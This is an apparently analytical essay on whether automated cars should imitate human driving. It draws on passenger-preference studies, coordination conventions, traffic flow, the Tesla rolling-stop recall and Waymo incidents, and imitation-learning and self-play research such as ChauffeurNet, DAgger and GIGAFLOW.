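The acceptance argument is that a car should drive as its passengers do, because people trust a machine more when it seems to have human abilities and will feel at ease with a driving style they recognise. In *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020) make a version of this argument for their risk model, citing an experiment in which drivers preferred a driving style they thought was their own.

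That experiment comes from *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), whose other main finding supports the opposite conclusion. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile course in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In a later session they rode through parts of it as passengers in four simulated automated cars. One car replayed the student's own driving, one replayed another student's, one drove aggressively and one drove defensively. Basu and colleagues changed the scenery and smoothed out small steering wobbles so that the students would not recognise their own drives.

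On each task, between 80% and 93% of the students gave their highest rating to the style they thought was closest to their own, but between 46% and 67% of them were wrong about which style was closest. How defensively students thought they drove correlated strongly with how defensive a style they preferred (r = 0.86), but much more weakly with how defensively they actually drove (r = 0.40). On average, the students preferred a car that drove more defensively than they did.

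Kolekar and colleagues' summary is accurate, but it omits that many of the drivers were wrong about which style was theirs. A car fitted to a person's recorded driving would often be more aggressive than the one they would choose to ride in. Basu and colleagues warn against relying on demonstrations because people may be able to show how they drive but not how they want to be driven.

The experiment was small, and the simulator didn't move, which may have affected how fast the rides felt. The preference for defensive driving was statistically clear on only two of the four tasks. On one of the other two, several students had left more room than the defensive car did, and some of them disliked this when they saw it from the passenger seat. One student, watching a replay of their own driving, complained that the car "gave a lot of room", more than they would have left.

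Florida Atlantic University's later survey, *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?*, asked 352 people how they drove and how they would want a self-driving car to drive. Most wanted the car to drive less aggressively than they did. Those who already trusted AI and self-driving cars expected a style closer to their own. The survey matches the simulator result in a much larger group, although it recorded what people expected to like without putting them in a car. Aggressive drivers also wanted a somewhat more aggressive car than cautious drivers did, so people's own driving habits give some indication of their preferences.

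Passengers also feel safer in a car when they see certain personality traits in it. In research that the University of Michigan describes, riders rated their safety about 9% to 14% higher on a five-point scale if they thought the car was agreeable, conscientious or emotionally stable. Extroversion made no difference. The other three traits describe a considerate driver, and many human drivers lack them.

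The evidence on acceptance therefore favours a calm style that passengers find familiar. A car could drive this way without matching its owner's recorded drives or the average driver, or passing for a human. If a car feels trustworthy because it imitates people, passengers may trust it more than its abilities justify. IIHS already sees too much trust in partial automation, where a person still has to supervise the car. Misplaced trust matters less in a driverless taxi because the passenger has nothing to supervise.

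### Settling who goes first

Some encounters have more than one safe outcome. Suppose an automated car and another car reach opposite ends of a stretch of road at the same moment, and the road is wide enough for only one. Either could go first safely if the other waits. The table gives some invented delays, with the automated car's first.

| | Other driver goes | Other driver waits |
|---|---|---|
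| **Automated car goes** | They meet in the middle | 0 s, 3 s |
| **Automated car waits** | 3 s, 0 s | 6 s, 6 s |

In the two good outcomes, one car goes and the other waits. In either case, neither driver can do better by changing only their own choice. A planner designed only to avoid collisions can't choose between these outcomes. It can ensure safety by always waiting, but then both cars may sit there for 6 s.

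People usually solve this with conventions. The first to arrive goes, the driver with more room pulls over, or one of them flashes the headlights. *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles* (Dong, van Arem and Farah, 2025) defines socially compliant driving as behaving predictably and meeting other road users' social expectations in situations like this. Its examples include merging from a slip road, turning across oncoming traffic, and junctions without signals. The expectations include informal rules and local driving culture as well as the law. According to Dong and colleagues, researchers have done little to model how these norms differ between places.

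Once other drivers know that a car always yields, their best choice in the table is always to go, and they lose nothing by doing so. Alhuraish and colleagues cite a game-theoretic analysis that predicts widespread exploitation of such cars for this reason. On a busy street, the car might wait a very long time. To get its turn, it has to go sometimes, and other drivers have to believe that it will.

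This argument is a stronger reason to copy people than the prediction argument, because the right move depends on what other drivers expect, which can't be worked out from physics. It supports driving like the people in a particular place, and a car that matched drivers in Phoenix might be a poor match for those in Rome.

Crash records show little evidence that automated cars fail badly at these encounters. Jang found that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Waymo's figures show 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 its benchmark predicts. Jang also cites a 2024 study that found automated vehicles' accidents about twice as frequent in turning conditions, but that study included cars with driver assistance as well as fully automated ones. Crash records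 would also miss most poor coordination, because a cautious car can avoid nearly every crash at a junction and still hesitate and hold up other drivers.

Conventions can also change. Drivers who accept a smaller gap ahead of a Waymo car have arguably begun to follow a new convention, in which the automated car gives way. Whether that is acceptable depends mostly on how much delay the car's passengers and the drivers behind it will tolerate.

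Human driving conventions rely partly on signals that a driverless car can't easily send, such as a nod or a wave. An automated car might do better with a clear signal of its own, such as stopping well short of a narrow stretch of road to show that it is waiting. A person might never do this, but other drivers would probably understand it.

### Keeping traffic moving

An over-cautious car delays other people. The traffic-flow argument is that automated cars leave larger gaps and react more slowly than people, so roads carry fewer vehicles, and that more human-like driving would restore the lost capacity.

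A simple calculation shows how much is at stake. The number of vehicles passing a point each hour is 3,600 divided by the average time between one front bumper and the next. If the headway to the vehicle in front is $h$ seconds, each vehicle is $L$ metres long and the speed is $v$, then

$$q = \frac{3600}{h + L/v}$$

At 15 m/s, a lane of 5 m cars carries about 1,960 vehicles an hour with headways of 1.5 s, and about 1,270 with headways of 2.5 s. If one car in ten keeps the longer headway and the rest keep the shorter one, the flow is about 1,860, a loss of 5%. A few cautious cars therefore make little difference on an open road, but one that hesitates at a junction can block everyone behind it.

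Studies disagree about how automated cars affect traffic. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) attributes this largely to researchers' assumptions. Studies that assume automated cars will communicate with one another and travel close together often predict higher capacity or smoother traffic. Studies of commercial systems on real roads have reported cautious headways, delayed responses and string instability, in which each driver or system reacts more strongly than the one ahead, so a small slowdown grows as it passes back along a line of cars. If the first car slows by 1 m/s and each car behind it slows by 10% more than the one in front, the tenth car behind the first slows by about 2.6 m/s.

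The premise about real systems has some support, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Human drivers also produce stop-and-go waves, and a car designed to damp them would improve traffic flow by driving less like a person. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* cites work in which automated cars influenced the people around them in ways that made traffic more stable and reduced fuel use. An engineer who thinks a headway is too long can also shorten it without referring to how people drive.

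At 15 m/s, shortening the headway from 2.5 s to 1.5 s removes 15 m of stopping room. Alhuraish and colleagues instead recommend adding at least 2 m of buffer on highways to allow for close cut-ins, though other drivers may fill that space too. The traffic-flow argument supports limiting delay and unnecessary braking. Human driving is useful here mainly as a rough guide to how much delay other road users will tolerate.

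### Copying people's faults

The general objection to making cars drive like people is that people drive badly. They speed, follow too closely, and drive when they are drunk or tired. A policy that closely matches their driving will tend to reproduce the results.

The types of crash that automated cars avoid partly support this objection. In the IIHS study, Waymo's driverless cars had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile than human drivers. Jang found that single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of people's, between a fifth and just over half of the human share, depending on which crashes are counted. In these crashes, such as hitting a pole or a tree, nobody else has to predict what the car will do, so driving like a person offers little benefit.

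Supporters can reply that a designer could keep people's timing and conventions but leave out their lapses, much as Cornelisse suggests with hard limits on collisions and road departures. This works for faults that are easy to recognise, but it is harder when a common habit is also an offence, such as rolling through stop signs.

### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla put that habit into its software. From October 2020, some cars with the test version of its "Full Self-Driving" system could pass through all-way stop junctions without stopping. (At an all-way stop, every approach has a stop sign.) The system still required a person to supervise it. Tesla's recall report to NHTSA in January 2022 listed the conditions for a rolling stop:

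- The driver had enabled the feature in the settings.
- The car was travelling below 5.6 mph (2.5 m/s).
- The system detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.
- The car had sufficient visibility as it approached.
- Every road entering the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car was supposed to stop completely. The conditions were stricter than those many people apply to themselves. A driver rolling through an empty junction at 2 m/s in good visibility would easily have met them.

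NHTSA officials met Tesla twice that month to discuss the feature, and Tesla agreed to disable it. Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles and updated their software over the internet. The company said it knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the feature, but the recall report described it as a safety defect because entering such a junction without stopping could increase the risk of a collision.

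The lack of known crashes is only modest evidence that the feature was safe, because relatively few cars had it and a driver was supposed to be watching. The conditions also depended on the car's perception. If the system missed a cyclist, it would wrongly treat the junction as empty, and a full stop would have given it another second or two to detect the cyclist. Stopping also helps drivers coordinate, since at an all-way stop they work out whose turn it is partly by seeing who stopped first.

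The Phoenix crash suggests that a rolling stop might still have been easier for the driver behind to anticipate, but here the regulator's concern about collisions outweighed any benefit of driving like other people.

### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo's cars have more recently started to drive somewhat like people. Press reports from San Francisco in 2025 described them setting off more promptly and pushing into gaps where they would once have waited. The company said that its cars had been too passive and that passive cars disrupt the traffic around them, which is close to the coordination and traffic-flow arguments.

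Several incidents around the same time drew attention to whether Waymo's cars obey traffic law. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but could not ticket anyone because the car had no driver. In October NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus. Officials in Austin reported a series of similar cases, and in December Waymo issued a software recall over the problem.

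None of this establishes that assertiveness was the cause. Even a cautious car can pass a school bus if its software misreads the situation. Waymo's published crash rates remained far below its human benchmarks through June 2026, but they combine several years of driving, so they can't isolate the effect of the change in driving style.

Crash rates also leave out much of what other road users complain about. The opinion article *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) mentions blocked bike lanes and obstructed emergency crews as well as school buses. In July 2026 NHTSA warned that it had found a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Tsipursky wants federal standards to require companies to show what their cars will do when an officer waves traffic through against the signal, or when an ambulance needs a junction cleared. A more assertive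 car might clear the junction faster, but it first has to recognise that the officer's instructions override the traffic light.

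## Copying human drivers from recorded data

Drivers rarely explain how they judged a gap or why they braked when they did, but sensors can record their actions. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict those actions, so nobody has to write down what good driving is.

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, give the training objective in its usual form:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

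Here $D$ is the collection of recordings, $s$ is what the car observed, $a$ is what the human did, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability the policy gives to that action. Training adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Recordings usually contain positions rather than pedal or steering movements, so Lu and colleagues inferred the steering and acceleration that would have produced each movement. For their cloned policy, they divided the possible actions into 217 combinations, with 31 levels of one control and 7 of the other.

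### One training step

Suppose a car is 0.3 m to the left of its lane's centre, and the human driver steered slightly right. Partway through training, a policy with only three actions gives a probability of 0.2 to steering left, 0.5 to going straight and 0.3 to steering right. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the negative log of the probability given to the driver's action: −ln 0.3 = 1.20.

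The network produces a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities. For each score, the training program calculates a slope, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that score rises. With the standard conversion, the slope is the action's probability, minus 1 if the human took that action. The slopes are therefore 0.2, 0.5 and −0.7. The program multiplies each slope by a small step size and subtracts the result from the score. With a step size of 0.1, the probability of steering right rises from 0.30 to 0.32 and the loss falls to 1.13.

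The program adjusts the weights that produce the scores, averaging over a batch of examples each time, and repeats this until the predictions stop improving. Lu and colleagues used batches of 256 examples in their experiment.

The loss depends only on the probability the policy assigns to the human's action, so it doesn't distinguish dangerous mistakes from harmless ones. If the policy had assigned all of the other 0.7 to steering left, towards oncoming traffic, the loss would still have been 1.20.

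### How small errors grow

At 15 m/s, a car pointing 1° away from the direction of its lane moves sideways by about 0.26 m every second, and after 3 s it is almost 0.8 m off course. Human drivers correct their steering long before that, so the recordings contain few examples of a car in this position. A policy trained on them makes a larger error there, and the car drifts into a position that is even rarer in the recordings. Researchers call this mismatch between the training data and the situations the policy meets on the road "distributional shift" or "covariate shift".

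Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

$J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total cost over a drive of $T$ steps, $J(\pi^*)$ is the human's, and $\varepsilon$ is the policy's error rate. With an error rate of 0.001, the expected extra cost over 90 steps (9 s at ten steps a second) can be as high as 0.001 × 90² = 8.1. If each error added one unit of cost and had no later effects, the expected extra cost would be 0.001 × 90 = 0.09.

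The square appears because $\varepsilon$ is an average over the whole drive. In the worst case, all the errors fall on the first step, which then has a 9% chance of going wrong. If the car errs there and never recovers, it incurs the maximum cost of 1 on all 90 steps, so the expected cost is 0.09 × 90 = 8.1. If errors are equally likely at every step, the expected cost is about 4, but it still roughly quadruples when the drive is twice as long.

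The bound assumes that the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1 and that the human always does the same thing in the same situation. The error rate is the chance that the policy chooses a different action from the human, measured in situations the human encountered rather than those the policy's own actions lead to. Since steering is continuous, researchers must also decide how large a difference counts as an error. The bound describes the worst case, so a real car may do far better.

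The extra cost depends heavily on whether the car can recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues also prove a bound of $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the human takes over immediately afterwards. If $u$ is 5, the example's extra cost is at most 0.45. However, this bound requires the error rate to be 0.001 in the situations the policy itself reaches.

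DAgger, an algorithm by Ross and colleagues, aims to train a policy on the situations that its own mistakes lead to. The policy drives, an expert labels each situation it reached with the correct action, and the program adds the labelled situations to the data and retrains the policy. This repeats for several rounds. Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a racing game. On a public road, letting a half-trained policy make mistakes is dangerous, and people find it hard to say exactly how they would have steered when they weren't steering.

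Expert labels can't remove the problem entirely. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid the squared growth in the worst case, even if it can consult the expert. Some mistakes can't be corrected. A car that has drifted half a metre in an empty lane can steer back, but one that has pulled out in front of a lorry may have no good action left.

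### Braking because the car is already braking

A cloned policy can also predict human actions correctly for the wrong reason. Suppose a 9 s recording, divided into 90 steps, contains one stretch of braking, and the policy's inputs include the car's recent motion. A policy that repeats what the car was just doing will be wrong on only two steps, when the driver starts braking and when the driver stops. It will be right on the other 88 steps, or 98% of the time, but it will never start to brake when it drives the car itself.

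*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes the general problem of a policy relying on something that accompanies the human's action but doesn't cause it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies the version in which the policy repeats the previous action. In the closely related inertia problem, a policy learns from the speed reading that a stationary car stays stationary, so it never sets off.

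More recordings of the same kind won't help, because repeating the last action is just as accurate in them. Open-loop tests don't reveal the fault either, since they supply the human's past motion at every step. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, describe the typical result as low error on recorded data but poor driving in closed loop.

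Engineers can hide the misleading input only if they know which one it is. De Haan and colleagues proposed a more general method that tests possible causes by letting the policy act, but they validated it only in simplified settings. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked to direct the network towards what mattered to them. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each form of the problem has so far needed its own fix, unless developers collect expert labels as in DAgger. Some researchers dispute the name and attribute these failures to covariate shift. In either case, the fault becomes visible only when the policy is run and its actions affect what happens next.

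### Few recordings of danger

Ordinary drivers seldom crash, and companies usually record careful ones, so the recordings give a policy very little evidence about how to get out of dangerous situations. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, 2019) reports that cloned policies performed well in complex simulated scenes, including in unfamiliar surroundings. But bias in the data, overfitting, other moving road users and unstable training still caused failures.

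Adding ordinary traffic may not help much. Du, Acerbo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Demonstrations of Critical Driving Behaviours Using Driver's Risk Field*, describe a plateau at which more data stops improving a policy. To address this, they turn recorded scenes into dangerous ones by letting the Driver's Risk Field, a risk model, control the speed of the surrounding cars. Each car can be aggressive or cautious, so five cars give 32 combinations, and a program searches for the one the policy handles worst. They then use the same risk model to generate examples of the driving they want and retrain the policy on them.

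Du and colleagues also train the policy to recover when it strays from the human's path. They let it drive for the first part of a clip, which takes it off that path, then penalise it for every difference from the recorded driver during the rest. This is a form of closed-loop training that doesn't need an expert to be available, but the recorded path is only a substitute for an expert's advice. If the policy reaches a junction 2 s late, for example, the human's original timing may no longer be safe.

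### ChauffeurNet and its artificial mistakes

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) tested how far imitation could go with much more data than ALVINN, the road-following network of 1988. The researchers, at Waymo, had about 26 million examples, the equivalent of 60 days of continuous driving by experts.

ChauffeurNet takes a top-down picture of the scene as input, rather than camera images. The picture covers 80 m by 80 m and shows lanes, traffic lights, the route and boxes for other road users. The model outputs ten future positions for the car at intervals of 0.2 s. Because other components handled perception and control, the experiment mostly tested imitation.

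The plain version failed in places where a person would have had little difficulty. It sometimes got stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street, or hit it. Bansal and colleagues made three main changes:

- They deleted the car's past motion from half the training examples. Otherwise the network could learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car was already slowing down.
- They altered some recorded paths by moving the car up to 0.5 m along each axis and turning it by up to 60°, then drew a smooth path back to where the human had ended up. These examples taught the network to recover. They counted for a tenth as much as real ones so that it wouldn't learn to swerve.
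- They added penalties for overlapping another road user or leaving the road. Some altered paths ran into things, which gave the network artificial crashes to learn from. For a random half of the examples, they switched off imitation altogether and left only the penalties and some supporting prediction tasks.

They then tested successive versions in closed-loop simulation, with 20 variations of each situation. When the car started off-centre on the approach to a bend, the version without altered paths never recovered. With those paths added, the car recovered in 50% of runs, and the final version recovered every time. On a street with a parked car, the final version collided in 10% of runs, while every earlier version collided in about half. Some runs began too fast for the car to get round in time, so the 10% doesn't measure its normal collision rate.

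Penalties also had drawbacks. When following a slow car, the final version twice tried to pass it and grazed the edge of the road. A version that merely gave imitation less weight did better in that situation.

In the open-loop test, the plain version's predictions were closer to the human drives than the final version's, even though the plain version drove much worse. ChauffeurNet also drove a real car, handling stop signs and turns, but Bansal and colleagues said it was not yet fully competitive with conventional planners.

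### Adding a penalty for crashing

Lu and colleagues, also largely at Waymo, combined cloning with reinforcement learning. Their policy tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

The first term is the reward the policy collects while driving in simulation, where $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The reward $R$ is zero in normal driving and turns negative when the car comes within 1 m of another vehicle or the road edge. It does not measure driving style, which the policy has to learn from people. The second term is the cloning objective, weighted by $\lambda$.

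The data covered more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, split into 10-second clips. Lu and colleagues used a separate model to estimate how likely each clip was to produce a collision or near miss when Waymo's planner drove it in simulation, so they could pick out the hardest ones. A run failed if the car touched anything or left the road. The table shows policies trained on the hardest 10% of clips.

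| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all clips | Distance covered, compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation (MGAIL) | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Cloning with reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

MGAIL runs the policy in simulation and trains it to produce whole drives that resemble human ones. The headline 38% reduction in failures on the hardest clips is relative to MGAIL, and the reduction relative to plain cloning is 55%.

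MGAIL failed slightly less often than the combined policy on the full test set and covered more distance. Some of the combined policy's safety may come from its lower speed, though Lu and colleagues found in a separate test that a small reward for progress got the car further without a major loss of safety. Reinforcement learning alone produced swerving and abrupt acceleration, which supports their case for keeping the human data.

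Plain cloning's 3.64% failure rate means one failure every four and a half minutes of simulated driving. That would be far too many on a real road, but log replay inflates the number. Lu and colleagues examined 40 of the combined policy's failures, and in 15 of them a replayed vehicle hit the policy's car because that car was no longer where the human driver had been. The same happened in 6 of 40 MGAIL failures, so replay may have hidden part of the combined policy's advantage.

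### Larger models and more driving

Language models improve predictably as developers increase their size, data and computing power. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, tested whether the same holds for driving. They used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers and trained 84 models, the largest with 118 million parameters. Each model used the previous 5 s of movement to predict the next 11 s for eight road users at once. It predicted one small movement after another, much as a language model predicts words.

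The best loss achievable with an amount of computing $C$ followed the curve

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + L_\infty$$

where $b$ is negative and $L_\infty$ is a floor that more computing doesn't lower. With ten times the computing, the best choice was a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many examples. The best driving models were around 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing, and needed more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this is partly because so much driving consists of going straight.

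They also found a cheaper source of data in the other vehicles that a car records alongside its own driver. Ten miles of driving recorded from other vehicles were as useful as two to three miles recorded from the car's own driver. All the data came from Waymo's own cars, so this ratio may not apply to recordings made in other ways.

Before the closed-loop tests, Baniodeh and colleagues briefly trained each model further, still open-loop, with a planned route as an extra input. During the tests, the model sampled 128 possible trajectories every 0.1 s. A program picked one that was close to the rest and made good progress, and the car followed its first 0.1 s. The surrounding traffic included both replayed vehicles and simulated ones that could react.

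Failures fell steadily as training compute increased. This only appears to conflict with the ChauffeurNet result, because Bansal and colleagues compared models with different training objectives, whereas Baniodeh and colleagues changed only the scale of one design. Among models that differ only in scale, those that predict people's behaviour better also seem to drive better.

The closed-loop result is weaker evidence about safety than it seems, because a run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver. Fewer failures could mean fewer collisions or progress closer to the human's. Baniodeh and colleagues also caution that their experiments covered too narrow a range of computing power to establish a scaling law for closed-loop driving.

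In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo says it prefers a few large models that learn from data to many small ones built on engineers' assumptions. But it rejects a single network from camera to steering because such a network's decisions are hard to understand. A separate system, also partly learned, checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law and can block it. Waymo also trains and tests its cars in closed-loop simulation with traffic that reacts to them. Its low crash rates therefore reflect the combined system and can't show how safe a policy trained only to copy human drivers would be.

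Tesla has gone further towards a single network. According to its release notes, version 12 of "Full Self-Driving", which reached customers widely in 2024, replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code with one network trained on millions of video clips. Wayve, a London company, has also built its system around end-to-end learning.

### Choosing among manoeuvres that pass a safety check

*High-Level Decision Making for Automated Highway Driving via Behavior Cloning*, by Wang, Fernandez and Stiller at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), uses cloning only to choose a manoeuvre, such as changing lane or merging into a particular gap. Conventional software then drives the car.

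The policy first lists the manoeuvres that the map and traffic rules allow. For each one, it runs 500 short simulations in which the surrounding drivers behave in slightly different ways, which takes about 50 ms on a laptop. It averages the results into seven features between 0 and 1: progress, time needed, chance of success, comfort, risk, and the effects on the speed and comfort of the most affected driver nearby. Finally it gives the manoeuvre a score:

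$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta \cdot f}}$$

The vector $f$ holds the seven features, $\theta$ holds their weights, and the car chooses the manoeuvre with the highest score. Cloning supplies only the weights. Training adjusts them until the manoeuvres that drivers chose in drone recordings of German motorways tend to score highest.

Safety comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe distances and right of way. The car may move sideways only if the gap satisfies these formulas. If another driver's action makes the gap unsafe, emergency braking overrides the manoeuvre. These rules protect the car if a weight is badly learned, as long as its perception is correct and other drivers stay within the limits the formulas assume.

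Drivers often don't follow these formulas. With the recommended settings, only 76% of 12,380 recorded lane changes complied, although none led to a crash. When Wang and colleagues assumed that the driver ahead wouldn't brake at full force without reason, compliance rose to 92%. A strict check can therefore prevent a cloned policy from driving as people ordinarily do.

The policy picked the same gap as the human driver in 94.4% of merging examples it hadn't trained on. For lane changes, it matched the driver's choice 79.5% of the time. However, drivers stayed in their lane in 78% of all the lane-change examples, so a policy that never changed lane would have scored nearly as well if the test examples had the same mix.

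In 1,000 simulated merges into dense traffic, the learned policy resorted to emergency braking 22 times, compared with 181 times for a hand-written policy that headed for the nearest gap. The hand-written policy also took about 2 s longer to merge on average. It didn't predict whether other drivers would yield, so some of the learned policy's advantage probably came from the simulations rather than the cloned weights.

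Wang, Fernandez and Stiller later extended the method to junctions without traffic lights in *Learning Safe and Human-like High-level Decisions for Unsignalized Intersections*. The car chooses between braking evenly, approaching fast in case the road is clear, and slowing early. They compared the learned policy with two hand-written ones, one that always braked evenly and one that always approached fast. All three obeyed the same safety conditions for entering the junction. In the table, distance is the average gap between the car and the recorded human, and hard braking is the share of drives in which the car had to use its most uncomfortable braking.

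| Location | Measure | Even braking | Fast approach | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junctions with a fairly clear view | Distance | 8.46 m | 10.51 m | 9.94 m |
| | Hard braking | 5.0% | 17.1% | 9.7% |
| Junction with a badly blocked view | Distance | 9.98 m | 9.38 m | 9.51 m |
| | Hard braking | 2.5% | 30.3% | 7.3% |
| Roundabouts | Distance | 6.40 m | 6.31 m | 6.36 m |
| | Hard braking | 0.8% | 24.2% | 4.0% |
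| Roundabout absent from the training data | Distance | 6.58 m | 6.13 m | 6.02 m |
| | Hard braking | 0.4% | 13.4% | 0.9% |

The learned policy was closest to the human driver only at the unfamiliar roundabout, and only by a small margin. At the other locations, one of the fixed policies was closer. The learned policy's main advantage was that it drove faster than the even-braking policy while braking hard much less often than the fast one. The cautious hand-written policy was safer than the learned one at every location.

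All these results come from simulation. For the junctions, Wang and colleagues replayed recorded traffic but let a vehicle react when it came too close or was about to cross unsafely. This cut the average number of collisions per simulated drive from 2.3 with pure replay to 0.05.

### What the weights reveal

The KIT policy for junctions has eight weights that an engineer can read. They include 6.3 for progress, −6.8 for time needed, −3.2 for the chance of an emergency and 0.5 for comfort. Raising the chance of an emergency by 0.1 lowers a manoeuvre's score by 0.32, about as much as losing 0.05 of progress. If the car makes a strange choice, the engineer can check whether the simulations were wrong about the other drivers or whether a weight is too large or too small relative to the others.

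The engineer can also change the policy without retraining it. In the motorway study, Wang and colleagues excluded any gap with more than a 20% chance of emergency braking. This cut the number of fall-backs in dense traffic from 22 to 11, but merging took about 0.4 s longer.

But readable weights don't always have an obvious meaning. For motorway merging, the published weight on the chance of success is −1.0, which taken literally means that drivers avoid gaps they are likely to reach. Wang and colleagues conclude the opposite, that people prefer gaps with a good chance of success. The table may contain an error, or training may have given the weight a misleading sign because the features overlap, since a gap that is likely to work also tends to be quick and low in risk. The weights alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

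An engineer can't read off a weight for comfort or risk in a network with 118 million parameters. Changing the input and watching the output is more informative. Bansal and colleagues ran ChauffeurNet through 20 simulated scenes with a stop sign and 20 without, and it behaved correctly in all of them. This is good evidence that it stopped in those scenes because of the sign and not because of the car's earlier braking. They would have needed a separate test to find out whether it would also stop at a sign half hidden by a hedge.

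## Learning by simulated practice with a small amount of human data

A cloned policy copes badly with its own mistakes because human drivers rarely make them in the recordings. Practice in a simulator can supply the missing experience. In self-play, copies of the policy control the other road users. At first they all drive almost at random and crash constantly, but reinforcement learning gradually improves the policy and therefore the traffic around it. Self-play needs no recordings of human driving, but without them the policy doesn't learn how people drive.

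### Conventions that work only among copies

Suppose two cars meet head-on on a narrow road with no markings. They pass safely if both move to their own right or both to their own left, and collide otherwise. Each driver earns +1 for passing and −1 for a collision. If the other driver moves right with probability $p$, moving right earns $2p-1$ on average and moving left earns $1-2p$.

Early in training, $p$ might be 0.55 by chance. Moving right then gets an average reward of 0.10 and moving left gets −0.10, so training makes moving right more common, which raises its average reward further. If $p$ had started at 0.45, the copies would have learned to move left instead. Either policy ends up succeeding every time with copies of itself, but the one that moves left would crash into oncoming drivers in Boston.

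The same thing can happen with priority at junctions. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to run a real car. They then staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road that had to give way. None ended in a collision, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. Hiding the give-way lines from the policy changed the outcome of only one encounter. The copies had learned a way to settle who goes first that differs from the traffic code.

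Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested planners in 1,000 busy scenes with several kinds of traffic. A self-play policy scored 59 out of 100 among cars driven by the same kind of policy and 37 among replayed human drivers. They conclude that such policies overfit to their training partners. But two rule-based planners that had never trained in self-play also lost 29% and 41% of their scores, compared with 38% for the self-play policy, which weakens the evidence for overfitting. Replayed traffic may be harder to drive in because it doesn't react. However, SMART, a model trained on human recordings, scored higher among replayed drivers than among self-play ones, which suggests that familiarity with the traffic also matters.

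### GIGAFLOW and its nine reward terms

One remedy is to write more of the desired behaviour into the reward. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, did this at Apple with a simulator called GIGAFLOW. Their reward has nine terms, each in effect a short rule about driving:

- Agents gain reward for reaching waypoints and for moving forward along the road.
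- They lose reward for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, reversing, and crossing a stop line at a red light.
- One term covers staying centred in the lane and parallel to it, and another charges a small cost for each moment spent moving.

At the start of each episode, the simulator randomly draws most of the weights on these terms for each agent and shows each agent only its own. The traffic therefore includes cautious drivers, drivers who run red lights and a few who drive against the flow. After training, an engineer can choose a driving style by setting the weights, without retraining the policy.

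Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this reward minimalistic, but they had to make many other choices by hand. They kept red lights to 10 s or less so that law-abiding agents would never gain by running one. In their simulation, up to 5% of agents were occasionally blind to other vehicles and up to 10% braked sharply at random moments, so that the policy would learn to drive defensively.

A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took under ten days on eight graphics processors. The policy beat the best earlier planners on three benchmarks without training on data from any of those benchmarks. On nuPlan, for instance, it scored 93.8, against 92.2 for the previous best. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes built from Waymo recordings, and the researchers judged five of them to be both avoidable and the policy's fault.

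In a long simulation, the policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. Every car ran the same policy with its weights set for safety, and the researchers had removed the random disturbances used in training. The result therefore measures something very different from the roughly 829,000 km per police-reported crash that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite for American drivers.

The policy scored 0.62 on the 2023 version of the Waymo realism score, which measures how probable the recorded human behaviour is under a model. The best imitation model in the comparison scored 0.66. This is a good result for a policy trained without human driving data, although vehicles that stood still scored 0.50.

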